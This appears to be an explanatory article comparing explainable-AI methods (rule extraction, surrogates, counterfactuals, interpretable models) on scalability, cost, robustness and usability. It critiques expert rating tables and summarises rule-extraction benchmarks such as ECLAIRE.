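# Comparing rule extraction, surrogate models, counterfactuals and interpretable architectures on scalability, cost, robustness and usability

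## What are the four families, and how would one compare them?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Four families of methods recur in the field. Rule extraction derives IF-THEN rules that reproduce what a trained model does. A surrogate model is a simpler model that analysts fit to the original's outputs and read in its place. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of an input that would receive a different decision. An interpretable architecture is designed so that people can read the model's own structure, so it needs no separate explanation. Surveys and selection guides often grade these families as high, medium or low on scalability, computational cost, robustness and usability. The meaning of these grades depends on what each family produces and what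 can be measured about it.

### Why trained models are hard to read

In conventional software, a programmer writes the algorithm, so an expert can trace its logic to find out why it produced some output. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) point out in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a learned model has no human-written algorithm to trace. It consists of numbers that were adjusted during training until the predictions fit the data. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, describe the internal state of a modern model as possibly millions of interdependent variables, which are extremely hard to explain to a layperson. A black box is a model whose path from input to output a person cannot follow by reading it.

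A model can be opaque simply because it is large. A linear model is only a weighted sum, yet Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?* that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) attribute opacity mostly to the class of functions the model belongs to, and less to the algorithm that trained it. One can therefore look for a model in a more readable class, or translate an unreadable model into a readable one.

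Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sees a wide gap between explaining a black box and using an interpretable model, and argues for the interpretable model wherever the stakes are high. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but note that for many modern models nobody knows how to build an interpretable equivalent. The remaining options in those cases are rule extraction, surrogates and counterfactuals, which practitioners call post-hoc methods because they start from a finished model.

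### One loan model, four explanations

Suppose a lender scores applications with this formula, where income is in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.8 × debts − 1.2

The lender approves applications that score zero or above. An applicant with an income of 30 and two debts scores 1.5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = −1.3, so the lender refuses the loan. Suppose the formula is hidden, and an outsider can only submit made-up applications and see their scores. Each submission is one model call, the basic unit for measuring how much work a query-based method requires.

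Rule extraction might return the rule "IF one or more debts AND income under 40 THEN refuse". This rule is correct wherever it applies, because an applicant with one debt needs an income of at least 40, and each further debt raises that threshold. But it is incomplete, because it misses other applicants the lender refuses, such as one with no debts earning 20 or one with two debts earning 50. The income needed for approval is 24 + 16 × debts, so an exact set of rules needs a separate threshold for each number of debts (24, 40, 56, 72 and so on). Even for a model with two features, one must choose between a short list of rules and a complete one. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, lists completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover, as a separate measure of quality. The methods it reviews go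 back to 1988. Some only query the network, some derive rules from its individual units, and some combine the two.

A local surrogate returns slopes. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, generates altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. It picks the simple model *g* that minimises *L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)*, where *L* measures how badly *g* approximates the black box *f* near the input, *π* defines "near", and *Ω* penalises complexity, such as the number of features used. For the loan applicant, the slopes are +0.05 for each thousand pounds of income and −0.8 for each debt. They hold for every applicant because the hidden model is linear. In general, such slopes hold only near the input, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity does not imply fidelity elsewhere. The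 outsider also needs the model's scores. If the lender disclosed only "approve" or "refuse", slightly altered copies of this applicant would all be refused, and the surrogate's slopes would all be zero.

A counterfactual method returns a nearby application that succeeds. For the toy applicant, this could be an income of 56 with the same two debts, or the same income with no debts. Wachter and colleagues illustrate the standard form with another loan example, in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have secured the offer. They stress that several counterfactuals usually exist and that the smallest change may not be the most helpful. The toy applicant would also succeed with one debt and an income of 40. The model does not show whether £26,000 of extra income is easier to find than the money to clear two debts. A counterfactual offers recourse when it describes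 a change that the person can make.

An interpretable architecture returns the formula. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Anyone with the formula can work out the rule, the slopes and both counterfactuals, and can also see that one debt counts as much as £16,000 of income. A weighted sum is one kind of interpretable architecture. Guidotti and colleagues sort interpretable models into those that people read through feature weights, through rules, and through comparison with stored examples.

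These outputs differ in scope. The two counterfactuals are local explanations, which concern one prediction. The formula is a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, and a complete rule set would be one too.

The four families also differ in how far one can check them against the model. The usual check is fidelity, the share of inputs on which an explanation's predictions agree with those of the model it explains. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, distinguished fidelity from accuracy, the share of cases predicted correctly. Their algorithm, TREPAN, queries a neural network and grows a decision tree (a branching series of tests on the features) that imitates it. On heart-disease data, the network was right in 84.5% of test cases and the tree in 81.8%, while the two agreed in 94.1%. On a set of DNA sequences,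 the tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). When a tree is right where the network is wrong, its accuracy rises but its fidelity falls, so it explains the network less well.

### Where the families overlap

The families overlap, as TREPAN shows. It is historically a rule extraction method, and each path from its tree's root to a leaf reads as an IF-THEN rule. But the tree is fitted to another model's answers, which makes it a surrogate by definition. The same ambiguity appears in current comparisons. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) has a category called rule extraction, but the method in it is a global surrogate tree fitted to the outputs of XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees into one predictor. The paper puts LIME in a separate category of local surrogates.

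A single decision tree can act as a surrogate model and also supply extracted rules and counterfactuals. *ReasonX* (2026) fits a tree three levels deep to an XGBoost model, with a fidelity of 0.921 on held-out data. It then uses the tree to derive the rule behind a decision and contrastive rules, which describe the conditions for the opposite decision. Deeper trees would raise the fidelity but lengthen the rules. *ReasonX* also covers a tree of the same depth trained directly on the data. That tree makes the decisions itself, so it is an interpretable architecture and, unlike a surrogate, has no fidelity to measure.

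Feature attributions, which assign each feature a share of the credit for a prediction, can be grouped with surrogate models, though some surveys treat them as a fifth family. Lundberg and Lee showed that one can compute Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing a joint result among its contributors, by fitting a local linear surrogate with a particular weighting of the samples. They describe this method, KernelSHAP, as linear LIME plus Shapley values. In the toy model, suppose that the average applicant earns 50 and has one debt, which gives an average score of 0.5, and that income and debts vary independently. For an applicant who earns 30 and has two debts, income contributes 0.05 × (30 − 50) = −1.0 and debts contribute −0.8 × (2 − 1) = −0.8, lowering the score from 0.5 to −1.3.

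Other reviewers group the methods differently. Allana and colleagues classify counterfactuals as example-based methods, along with anchors, which are rules that hold in the region around a single input and could equally count as rule extraction. A grade for a whole family is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which methods the grader put in it.

### What one can measure on each yardstick

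Scalability is how the computation a method needs and the quality of its explanations change as the number of features, the dataset or the model grows. One measures it by repeating the explanation at increasing sizes and plotting the results, which depend on what is growing. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME's running time depends on the number of samples and the time per model call, not on the size of the dataset. The number of model evaluations needed for exact Shapley values doubles with each added feature. Quality can decline before running time becomes a problem. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments in which rule-based explainers failed to recover all the features in the true rule conditions as the number of features increased.

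Computational cost is the time, memory and model calls a method needs at a given size, and methods differ in when they need them. A global rule set or surrogate tree is computed once, and reading it afterwards takes almost no computation. LIME and most counterfactual searches start afresh for every applicant. An interpretable architecture requires all its work during design and training. A hybrid approach, which *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls amortized explanation, trains a second network once to produce explanations, then obtains each one in a single pass. On the Adult census data, a common test set, the paper reports 0.9869 seconds per person for a sampling method and 0.00015 seconds for a trained explainer. The second figure excludes training time, and the trained explainer's error was about three times as large.

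Whether the initial training saves time overall depends on how many explanations are needed, which a single grade for "cost" does not show. The break-even point is the training time divided by the time saved per explanation. For an image classifier, *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports about four and a half hours of training on four graphics processors, with a break-even point of roughly 1,200 explanations against a slow rival and 19,000 against a faster one. An operator who needs five hundred explanations would not recover the training time in either case.

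Robustness is how little an explanation changes, or how long it stays valid, and the word covers at least three separate tests. One test reruns the method on the same input. LIME draws random samples, so two runs can give different explanations. Its inventors thought it fairly robust to this noise, but *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) lists it as sensitive. The problem disappears on the toy model because any adequate sample of a straight line gives the same slope.

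Another test changes the input slightly and compares the explanations before and after. Sengupta and colleagues call the average distance between them the drift, Δ, and define a reliability index of 1 / (1 + Δ). When income in the loan model goes from 30 to 31, the slopes stay the same, so their drift is zero and their index is 1. The Shapley contribution of income rises from −1.0 to −0.95, as it should when the applicant earns more, so a lower index is not always a defect.

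The last test is retraining. Suppose the lender refits the model on new data and the constant changes from −1.2 to −1.4. The extracted rule remains correct and the slopes don't change. But of two counterfactuals that the same method produced, both valid before the update, only one still works. The applicant who cleared both debts now scores 0.1 and gets the loan, while the applicant who raised their income to 56 scores −0.2 and the lender refuses again. An income of 80 would still have been enough, but that is a much larger increase. For this reason *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) reports robustness together with distance and with coverage, the share of cases for which a method delivers a counterfactual. It also argues that published robustness scores are not comparable, because each method's developers chose the changed models they tested it on.

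Usability is whether an explanation's intended users can use it to predict, decide, contest or correct. The direct way to measure this is to run an experiment with those users on that task. Stefanowski describes the three usual levels of evaluation: experts doing real work, lay people doing simplified tasks, and proxy measures with no people involved. Proxy measures are the most common. Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility hard to measure, so they counted the nodes and symbols in their trees, and many researchers still do something similar. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found user studies in only 11%.

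Not every study with people measures usability. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 respondents chose the best explanations of animal photographs. ProtoPNet, a network that compares images with learned prototypes, won with 1,045 points against 763 and 643 for two rivals. The result shows which explanations people liked, but not that they could predict the classifier's next mistake. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that human evaluation should measure task performance, not whether users find an explanation plausible or satisfying.

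### Why there is no common score

Some quantities, such as running time and the number of model calls, can be compared across the families, but most measures of quality cannot. Fidelity suits rules and surrogates, but an interpretable architecture has perfect fidelity by construction, so the figure to look at is its accuracy. For a counterfactual, one can check validity, which is whether the decision changes. Beyond that, Stefanowski finds no clear guidelines for a single measure, and the usual criteria, such as closeness, few changed features and plausibility, can conflict. The reliability index is also hard to compare across families because it is defined for lists of feature scores. Rules and counterfactuals would need other measures of distance, and the resulting numbers would not share a unit.

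Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) give a deeper reason in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They describe an explanation as a statistic of a function, which reduces something complicated to a few numbers, as the mean and the median do for a distribution of incomes. The mean and the median are useful for different questions, and it would be absurd to test them on a set of distributions to find out which performs better. They accept that benchmarks can probe how explanations behave, but object to the idea that a benchmark could show what an explanation means.

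They add that the question being answered is clearer for some families than for others. A counterfactual shows what would have to change. Attributions are meant to show which features were important, but different methods give very different answers, so they cannot all be formalising the same idea. In the toy model, even a single method can give different answers. If the applicant is compared with a poorer population, with an average income of 25 and no debts, the Shapley contribution of income becomes +0.25. Income now counts in the applicant's favour instead of against, although the model, the application and the refusal are unchanged. Readable models have limits too. Bordt and colleagues note that inspecting an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature, can show whether it rates pneumonia patients as high-risk, but not whether it would discriminate against a disadvantaged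 group once in use.

One can compare the families once the question is fixed. The refused applicant wants to know what to do, and the counterfactuals show this directly. The extracted rule could mislead, because an income of 41 takes the applicant outside it but the score is still −0.75. An auditor may want to know whether the lender ever approves people with three debts. The applicant's two counterfactuals don't help with that, but the formula immediately shows that the lender does, from an income of 72. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore decline to recommend a universal benchmark, and ask evaluators to state the task, the people involved, the criterion of success and the trade-offs they accept.

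## Where do published ratings of these methods come from?

Several groups have published tables that score these families of methods against one another. Most of the scores are judgements by a few experts, based on other people's papers. The experts rate each method on each property, usually from 1 to 5, and a formula combines the ratings into a ranking. Weighted scores are sometimes reported to two decimal places, which makes them look like measurements.

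### The Explainability Solution Space

The Explainability Solution Space, a framework published in 2026, is an example of the procedure. It rates five kinds of explanation: SHAP (the group of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP), LIME, counterfactuals, rule extraction, and prototypes (typical examples chosen to represent a larger set). It gives each kind fixed scores from 1 to 5 on properties such as fidelity, efficiency, comprehensibility and actionability. For instance, LIME gets a 4 for fidelity, and rule extraction gets a 2 for efficiency.

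The framework then combines the scores into three results, for compliance, users and developers. In outline, each is a weighted sum that analysts adjust to the application:

result = context multiplier × (weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …)

The result for users is based on comprehensibility and actionability. When regulators and customers matter more in an application, the multipliers raise the results for compliance and users.

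None of the five is an interpretable architecture, so the ranking leaves out the option of replacing the black box with a readable model. Prototypes come closest, but here they are examples that illustrate a finished model, whereas a network such as ProtoPNet uses prototypes to make its decisions.

The framework's developers assigned the property scores based on a synthesis of the literature and expert calibration, and they call the weights first-order approximations. They list user studies, benchmarks on real transaction data and a sensitivity analysis of the weights as future work.

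They have applied the framework to employee attrition, city services and bank fraud. They regard the similar recommendations for attrition and fraud as preliminary evidence that the results generalise. But both applications use the same property scores and weighting functions, so some agreement is built in, and an error in a score, such as rule extraction's 2 for efficiency, would be repeated in both.

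### The bank fraud example

In the fraud example, a bank checks 4.2 million transactions a day, or about 49 a second on average. Each transaction has 87 features, and the bank has 200 milliseconds to process it from start to finish. Under the framework, the bank would run SHAP by default, produce counterfactuals only for customers who receive an adverse decision, and extract rules periodically for compliance.

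The bank in the example is a representative profile, not a real deployment, and the developers analysed no new data. The latencies are therefore typical values for each kind of method, not measurements from this system.

In a weighted sum, a high score for comprehensibility can make up for a low score for efficiency, which is a weakness when there is a time limit. A method that needs 300 milliseconds could still score well, even though the bank cannot use it inside the 200-millisecond process. The developers therefore exclude rule extraction from the real-time process regardless of its utility score. They suggest that a future version should have a pass-or-fail test that separates work done during a transaction from work done offline.

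### Changing one score

This distinction affects the efficiency score because the bank would extract its rules offline and then only read them. A grader who considers the extraction might give rule extraction a 2, while one who considers daily use could justify a 4. Measured extraction times would help only the grader who is scoring the extraction.

The choice between these readings changes the ranking. With an efficiency score of 2, rule extraction has an efficiency-adjusted utility of 7.8, against 15.3 for SHAP. Adjusted utility grows almost in proportion to the efficiency score, so raising only that score to 4 would give rule extraction about 15.8 and put it ahead of SHAP. A score of 3 would give a little under 12, still well behind SHAP.

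So the ranking stays the same if the disagreement is one point, but not if it is two. SHAP's lead depends on a decision about what "efficiency" covers, and readers can't tell from the number 2 what was decided. The calculation does not show that rule extraction is the better choice for the bank.

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, avoid this difficulty by not grading cost. Their guide to designing explanations discusses four properties of each method: its scope, whether it explains behaviour or internal mechanisms, how much access to the model it needs, and its operational cost. Their summary table includes the first three and omits cost, which they describe as "highly variable". Cost depends on the model's architecture, the size of the input and the number of cases to explain.

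Dhar and colleagues choose SHAP for their example hospital, which can run only methods that need little computing. Yet they also note that KernelSHAP often needs hundreds of model queries and causes noticeable delays. This doesn't rule out SHAP, because the hospital has full access to its model and could use a faster version designed for that type of model. In a table with a single row for SHAP, both versions would have to share one cost score.

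### A second set of experts

If experts who read the same literature arrived at similar scores, the lack of direct measurement would matter less. A second table allows a partial check. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten methods from 1 to 5 and combined the scores into a measure of how well each might satisfy the European Union's AI Act. Six of the ten bear most directly on the families compared here:

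| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Completeness | Stability | Resistance to attack | Sparsity | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Surrogate decision tree | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| RuleFit (rules from many trees) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
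| Anchors (local rules) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The first three columns concern faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model. LIME gets a 2 in all three, whereas the Explainability Solution Space gives it a 4 for fidelity. The definitions differ somewhat, and Sovrano and colleagues say their scores are meaningful only relative to the other methods in their table. Even so, the two tables would give someone choosing a method opposite impressions of LIME.

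The team first asked ChatGPT to estimate the scores. They then reviewed these estimates against the literature, settled disagreements by rereading the relevant papers, and changed every initial score. To select popular methods, they took more than 100 algorithms from 30 surveys and kept those that at least ten surveys mentioned.

Scores that summarise many papers can rest on different tests, even within a single column such as stability. Sovrano and colleagues define stability as giving similar explanations for similar inputs. But they score DiCE 1 because its counterfactuals change from run to run, LIME 1 because it is sensitive to sampling, and the decision tree 1 because small changes in the data can alter it. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a developer fixed DiCE's random seed, reruns would give identical counterfactuals, but a slightly different applicant might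 still receive very different advice.

One point on this column can change the final ranking. Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. For this article, Sovrano and colleagues average three results: faithfulness, robustness and sparsity. DiCE's scores work out as follows, with each result divided by five to put it on a scale up to 1:

- Faithfulness is the average of 5 and 3, which is 4, or 0.80.
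- Robustness counts stability fully and resistance to attack at half weight: (1 + 0.5 × 4) / 1.5 = 2, or 0.40.
- Sparsity is 4, or 0.80.

DiCE's overall score is the average of these, 0.67, which ties it for third with two other methods, behind SHAP (0.80) and Anchors (0.68). If its stability were 2 instead of 1, its robustness would be 0.53 and its overall score 0.71, which would put it second.

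SHAP's lead is more secure, but its two 5s for faithfulness apply to exact Shapley values. Sovrano and colleagues note that approximations such as KernelSHAP can be less faithful. If an approximate version were given two 4s instead, SHAP would still lead with 0.73, but with two 3s it would drop to 0.67, just behind Anchors.

The published sensitivity test varies the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction but keeps the scores fixed. The rankings hold under these changes. For some of the Act's requirements, no other result was possible, because all the relevant weights were equal, and adding the same amount to equal weights leaves a weighted average unchanged.

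This second table also omits interpretable architectures, and it includes decision trees and rules only as explanations of another model. Guidotti and colleagues compare interpretable models only with one another, in a separate table. They judge rule-based models to be typically unstable. Readers cannot combine the two tables, because each score is relative to the other methods in the same table.

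### Pooling ten ranking procedures

Another approach combines scores that the user supplies. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a tool that first filters a list of 113 methods by properties such as data type and scope. The user then uploads scores for the remaining methods, from benchmarks, experiments or surveys, and sets a weight for each criterion.

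The tool ranks the candidates with ten established procedures. Some add up weighted scores, some measure the distance from an ideal or average candidate, and some compare candidates in pairs. It then combines the ten rankings with a Borda count. With four candidates, the first in each ranking gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. Combining the rankings reduces the effect of any single procedure's quirks, but a wrong score can still distort the result because all ten procedures use the same table.

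In a medical example, the tool compares three ways of explaining a diabetes model. Tree SHAP, the version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, receives 19 points, KernelSHAP receives 6 and LIME receives 5. A table with one row for SHAP would hide the 13-point gap between these two versions.

The weights in that example come from a formula called CRITIC. It gives a criterion more weight when the methods' scores on it differ widely and it does not duplicate other criteria. If all the methods score the same on a criterion, its weight is zero. This is a reasonable way to tell the methods apart, but the weights do not measure importance, since a doctor may care greatly about a criterion on which the three methods differ only slightly.

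The paper's credit example compares four methods on 23 criteria, and its sensitivity test reverses the tool's first recommendation. With the original weights, SHAP comes first with 29 points and LIME second with 20. The test reruns all ten procedures with each of twenty different sets of weights, which gives 200 rankings. LIME comes first in 81.5% of them and SHAP in 15%, and the paper concludes that LIME is the more robust and reliable choice.

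The way the test changes the weights largely explains this result. It adds the same amount, δ, to every weight and rescales them so that they again add up to one. With 23 criteria, the calculation is:

new weight = (old weight + δ) / (1 + 23δ)

The original weights run from about 0.025 to 0.105, so the most important criterion counts about four times as much as the least important. When δ is 0.4, the new weights are 0.042 and 0.050, which almost eliminates the differences in priority that the user set.

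Large negative values of δ reverse the order of the weights. When δ is −0.4, every weight becomes negative before rescaling, and dividing by the negative total makes them positive again in reverse order. The weights then range from 0.036 for the criterion that originally had the largest weight to 0.046 for the one that had the smallest. This reversal occurs in eight of the twenty settings, which account for 73 of LIME's 163 first places.

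SHAP comes first in 18 of 20 rankings under the two smallest changes (δ = ±0.021), which stay closest to the user's original priorities. The test therefore gives a user with those priorities little reason to replace SHAP with LIME. It does show that LIME does well when all the criteria count about equally.

This test also varies only the weights. The scores for the credit example come from *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a framework for evaluating explanations with human participants, and some of the differences between methods are small. On one five-point survey question, the average ratings for the four methods ranged from 2.87 to 3.30. Individual answers varied much more, with standard deviations between 0.85 and 1.20. The ranking procedures treat each average as exact. A test of the scores could resample the participants' answers, recalculate the averages and count how often the top-ranked method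 changes.

The paper's remaining example, hateful image detection, also starts from data about people, which is less common in this field than it should be. Seventy respondents aged 18 to 22 rated explanations on statements about understanding, usefulness, confidence, information and satisfaction. Trustworthiness received nearly half the total weight, 0.476, because a misleading explanation could have serious consequences. But respondents scored it by whether the explanation gave them more confidence in the model's decision, so a persuasive explanation of a wrong decision would score well. LIME ranked first in 98.5% of the weight tests, but those tests don't show whether confidence was the right thing to ask about.

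### The case for rating tables

Organisations still have to choose a method, whether or not anyone compares the options. Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) argue in *How to choose an Explainability Method?* that data scientists lack guidance on matching methods to the people who need explanations. Those people describe their needs in business terms, while researchers describe methods in technical terms, and a single need may depend on several technical properties. A table gives both groups a starting point. Dhar and colleagues present their own matches between methods and users as starting points rather than recommendations.

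Explicit scores and weights also make disagreement easier. An analyst who thinks rule extraction deserves a 4 for efficiency can change the number and see the effect, and a lawyer who thinks Article 86 requires more stability can do the same. Neither could do this with an expert's unexplained preference for SHAP. This benefit depends on publishing each score and the reason for it, because a critic can't recalculate the results from a table that shows only final ranks, or only "high" and "low".

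Vermeire and colleagues propose "ID cards" that describe each method's properties without grading how well it meets a particular need. Experts would fill in the cards from papers, code and their own experiments, and whoever chooses a method would document the analysis and the known risks of the choice. Vermeire and colleagues recognise that a general description can be too vague to apply to a particular case, while one written for a single case has to be redone for the next.

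## What does it take to extract rules from a trained model?

Rule extraction methods need very different amounts of work, although the Explainability Solution Space gives them a single efficiency score of 2 out of 5. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 ways of extracting rules and similar readable knowledge from trained models. Some need only the model's answers, while others work through its neurons layer by layer. Most of the methods below describe the whole model, but a few explain a single decision.

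### Fitting a tree to the model's answers

The simplest approach, called pedagogical, treats the model as a black box. An analyst runs the model on a set of inputs, replaces the true labels with the model's predictions, fits a decision tree to the result, and reads the rules from the tree. This works for any model, and the model's size matters only because larger models take longer to run.

Craven and Shavlik refined the approach in TREPAN. As a tree grows, fewer examples reach each branch, so TREPAN creates extra inputs and labels them with the network's predictions. They reported that it scales well to large networks and data with many features.

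Decision trees normally split on one feature at a time, which makes some simple patterns hard to find. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on 1,000 points, each with ten features between 0 and 1. A point belonged to class 1 if exactly one of its first two features was above 0.5 (the XOR pattern). Four rules describe this pattern completely, but splitting on either feature alone leaves the two classes about equally common on each side, so neither split looks useful. They fitted a tree to the predictions of a network that was 96.6% accurate and got an empty rule set that agreed with the network 53% of the time.

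That tree had two disadvantages. It came from C5.0, a standard tree-building program, which was set to discard apparently unhelpful features in advance. It also had only the original 1,000 points, whereas TREPAN could have created more. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) fitted a tree directly to the same kind of data with another program and reached 84.4% accuracy. When the class depended on three features instead of two, accuracy fell to 52.3%, little better than guessing.

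### Working through the layers

Decompositional methods look inside the network. Trieu and Son give the example of a small network with two binary inputs and hidden layers of four and two neurons. The network has learned XOR, so it should output 0 when the inputs are equal.

Extraction starts at the last hidden layer, where a decision tree gives the rule that the output is 0 whenever one particular neuron's activation is at most −0.37. A second tree shows that this happens when the activation of a neuron in the first hidden layer is either at most 0.22 or above 0.75. Two more trees show that the low value occurs when both inputs are 0, and the high value when both are 1. Combining these rules shows that equal inputs produce a 0. The trees succeed because the network has already combined the two inputs, so a single neuron is informative about the output even though neither input is on its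 own.

Most early work on extracting rules from neural networks covered networks with only one hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen) extended it to deeper networks. REM-D, a later version, uses a better decision tree algorithm and saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it extracts them.

In the XOR example, each premise (the IF part of a rule) had a single condition on a neuron. Substitution takes a lot of computation when premises have several conditions, because the number of rules multiplies. Suppose a rule in the last hidden layer is "IF A is high AND B is low AND C is high THEN refuse", where A, B and C are neurons, and the tree for each condition gives four rules in the layer below that make it true. Each rule for A can be combined with each rule for B and each rule for C, so the original rule becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules.

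The number of rules grows much faster at the next layer. If each of the replacement rules had two conditions, each of the 64 new rules has six. Replacing each of those conditions with four rules turns each of the 64 rules into 4⁶ = 4,096, or 262,144 in total. Some combinations will be contradictory or redundant, but the worst-case running time of DeepRED and REM-D is still exponential.

### Replacing a whole premise at once

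Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed ECLAIRE to avoid this multiplication. It works as follows:

1. Run the training inputs through the network, and record every hidden layer's activations and the final decision.
2. For each hidden layer, fit a tree that predicts the decision from that layer's activations, and turn the tree into rules.
3. For each of these rules, mark every training input as true or false according to whether the whole premise holds.
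4. Fit another tree that predicts this mark from the original input features. Keep the branches that lead to "true", and give them the rule's conclusion.

In the example, the conditions on A, B and C together become one true-or-false label. If the tree for that label has four "true" branches, it produces four rules instead of 64. A second rule whose tree has five such branches brings the total to nine. The method translates each hidden layer directly into input features, so extra layers add rules instead of multiplying them.

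This also gives a polynomial limit on the running time. A tree trained on *N* examples has at most *N* leaves, so each hidden layer produces at most *N* rules. ECLAIRE fits a new tree for each rule, and C5.0 needs time of order *N*²*m* for this, where *m* is the largest number of features or neurons in any layer. For *d* hidden layers, the total is therefore of order

*d* × *N* × *N*²*m* = *dN*³*m*.

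Checking which inputs satisfy each premise takes at most *N*² steps per rule, which fits within the same limit.

Extraction time grew much more slowly in practice than the cubic limit allows, under which doubling the data could multiply the time by eight. On MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset with 130,065 examples, using half of the training data roughly halved the extraction time and the number of rules, and fidelity fell by no more than half a percentage point.

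### The 2021 experiments

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods on a 2016 laptop, with a limit of six hours per run. They used five-fold cross-validation, which repeats training five times and tests on a different held-out fifth of the data each time. The table shows the averages for three of their six tasks. "Plain tree" is C5.0 fitted to the network's answers, and the numbers in brackets are the sizes of the network's hidden layers.

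| Task | Method | Fidelity | Seconds | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (64, 32, 16) | Plain tree | 53.0% | 0.2 | none useful |
| | DeepRED | 88.1% | 391 | 9,150 |
| | REM-D | 88.2% | 116 | 3,337 |
| | ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 4 | 87 |
| MiniBooNE (128, 64, 32, 16, 8) | Plain tree | 94.1% | 87 | 151 |
| | DeepRED | 86.4% | 3,983 | 263 |
| | REM-D | 87.3% | 2,981 | 1,183 |
| | ECLAIRE | 94.6% | 2,931 | 1,485 |
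| Letters, 26 classes (128, 64) | Plain tree | 60.3% | 5 | 468 |
| | DeepRED | 4.1% | 2,849 | 16,203 |
| | REM-D | 4.0% | 1,577 | 13,144 |
| | ECLAIRE | 55.7% | 473 | 1,219 |

On XOR, ECLAIRE is clearly the best of the four, although it needs 87 rules for a pattern that four rules can describe. On MiniBooNE, its fidelity is half a percentage point higher than the plain tree's, but it takes 34 times as long to run and produces ten times as many rules. Across MiniBooNE and the other three real datasets with two classes, ECLAIRE gained between 0.1 and 2 percentage points of fidelity over the plain tree and produced between two and ten times as many rules.

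DeepRED's short rule list on MiniBooNE results from heavy pruning. DeepRED and REM-D finished in time only when a branch needed at least 2 or 3% of all the examples before it could split. On the letters dataset they needed even stricter limits, and their fidelity was about that of random guessing among 26 classes.

ECLAIRE scored only 55.7% on the letters partly because, with so many classes, few examples satisfy any one premise, and trees handle such lopsided data badly. The choice of tree program mattered more. With CART, another standard program, ECLAIRE reached 85.3% with 3,706 rules in 100 seconds. A plain CART tree reached 85.2% with 1,094 rules in under two seconds.

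All these figures are somewhat optimistic, since the team chose each method's pruning setting by its results on the test data. Even so, a single efficiency score for rule extraction would be of little use, because extraction times on the same laptop and the same MiniBooNE network ranged from a minute and a half to more than an hour.

### Rule counts that change from fold to fold

The number of rules varies widely between folds. DeepRED extracted an average of 9,150 rules on XOR, with a standard deviation of 16,010. With five folds, that is possible only if one of them produced more than 30,000 rules. ECLAIRE averaged 87 rules, with a standard deviation of 16.

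Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication of rules. Trees are sensitive to their training data, so a condition that becomes four rules in one fold might become eight in another. If that happens to all three conditions in a premise, DeepRED produces 512 rules instead of 64. ECLAIRE fits a single tree to the premise, so a similar change would only increase the number of rules from four to eight.

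REM-D's developers had proposed a different cause: some trained networks have hidden layers that are harder to turn into rules. ECLAIRE's steadier counts are evidence against this, but each fold changes both the data and the network, so the experiment does not separate the two causes. Extracting rules repeatedly from one fixed network, using different samples of the data, would separate them.

Extracted rules can vary in quality even when their number stays steady. When Trieu and Son ran ECLAIRE on XOR networks with one hidden layer, its rules were 99.5% accurate in one fold and about 65% in another.

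Pedagogical methods also vary from run to run. In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) ran six extractors 100 times on each of eight datasets. On wine data, an ordinary decision tree averaged 144 rules, with a standard deviation of 41. CORTEX, a tree method that penalises errors on rare classes more heavily, averaged 22, with a standard deviation of 7. An analyst who retrains the model should therefore expect a noticeably different list of rules, even with a method that produces short lists.

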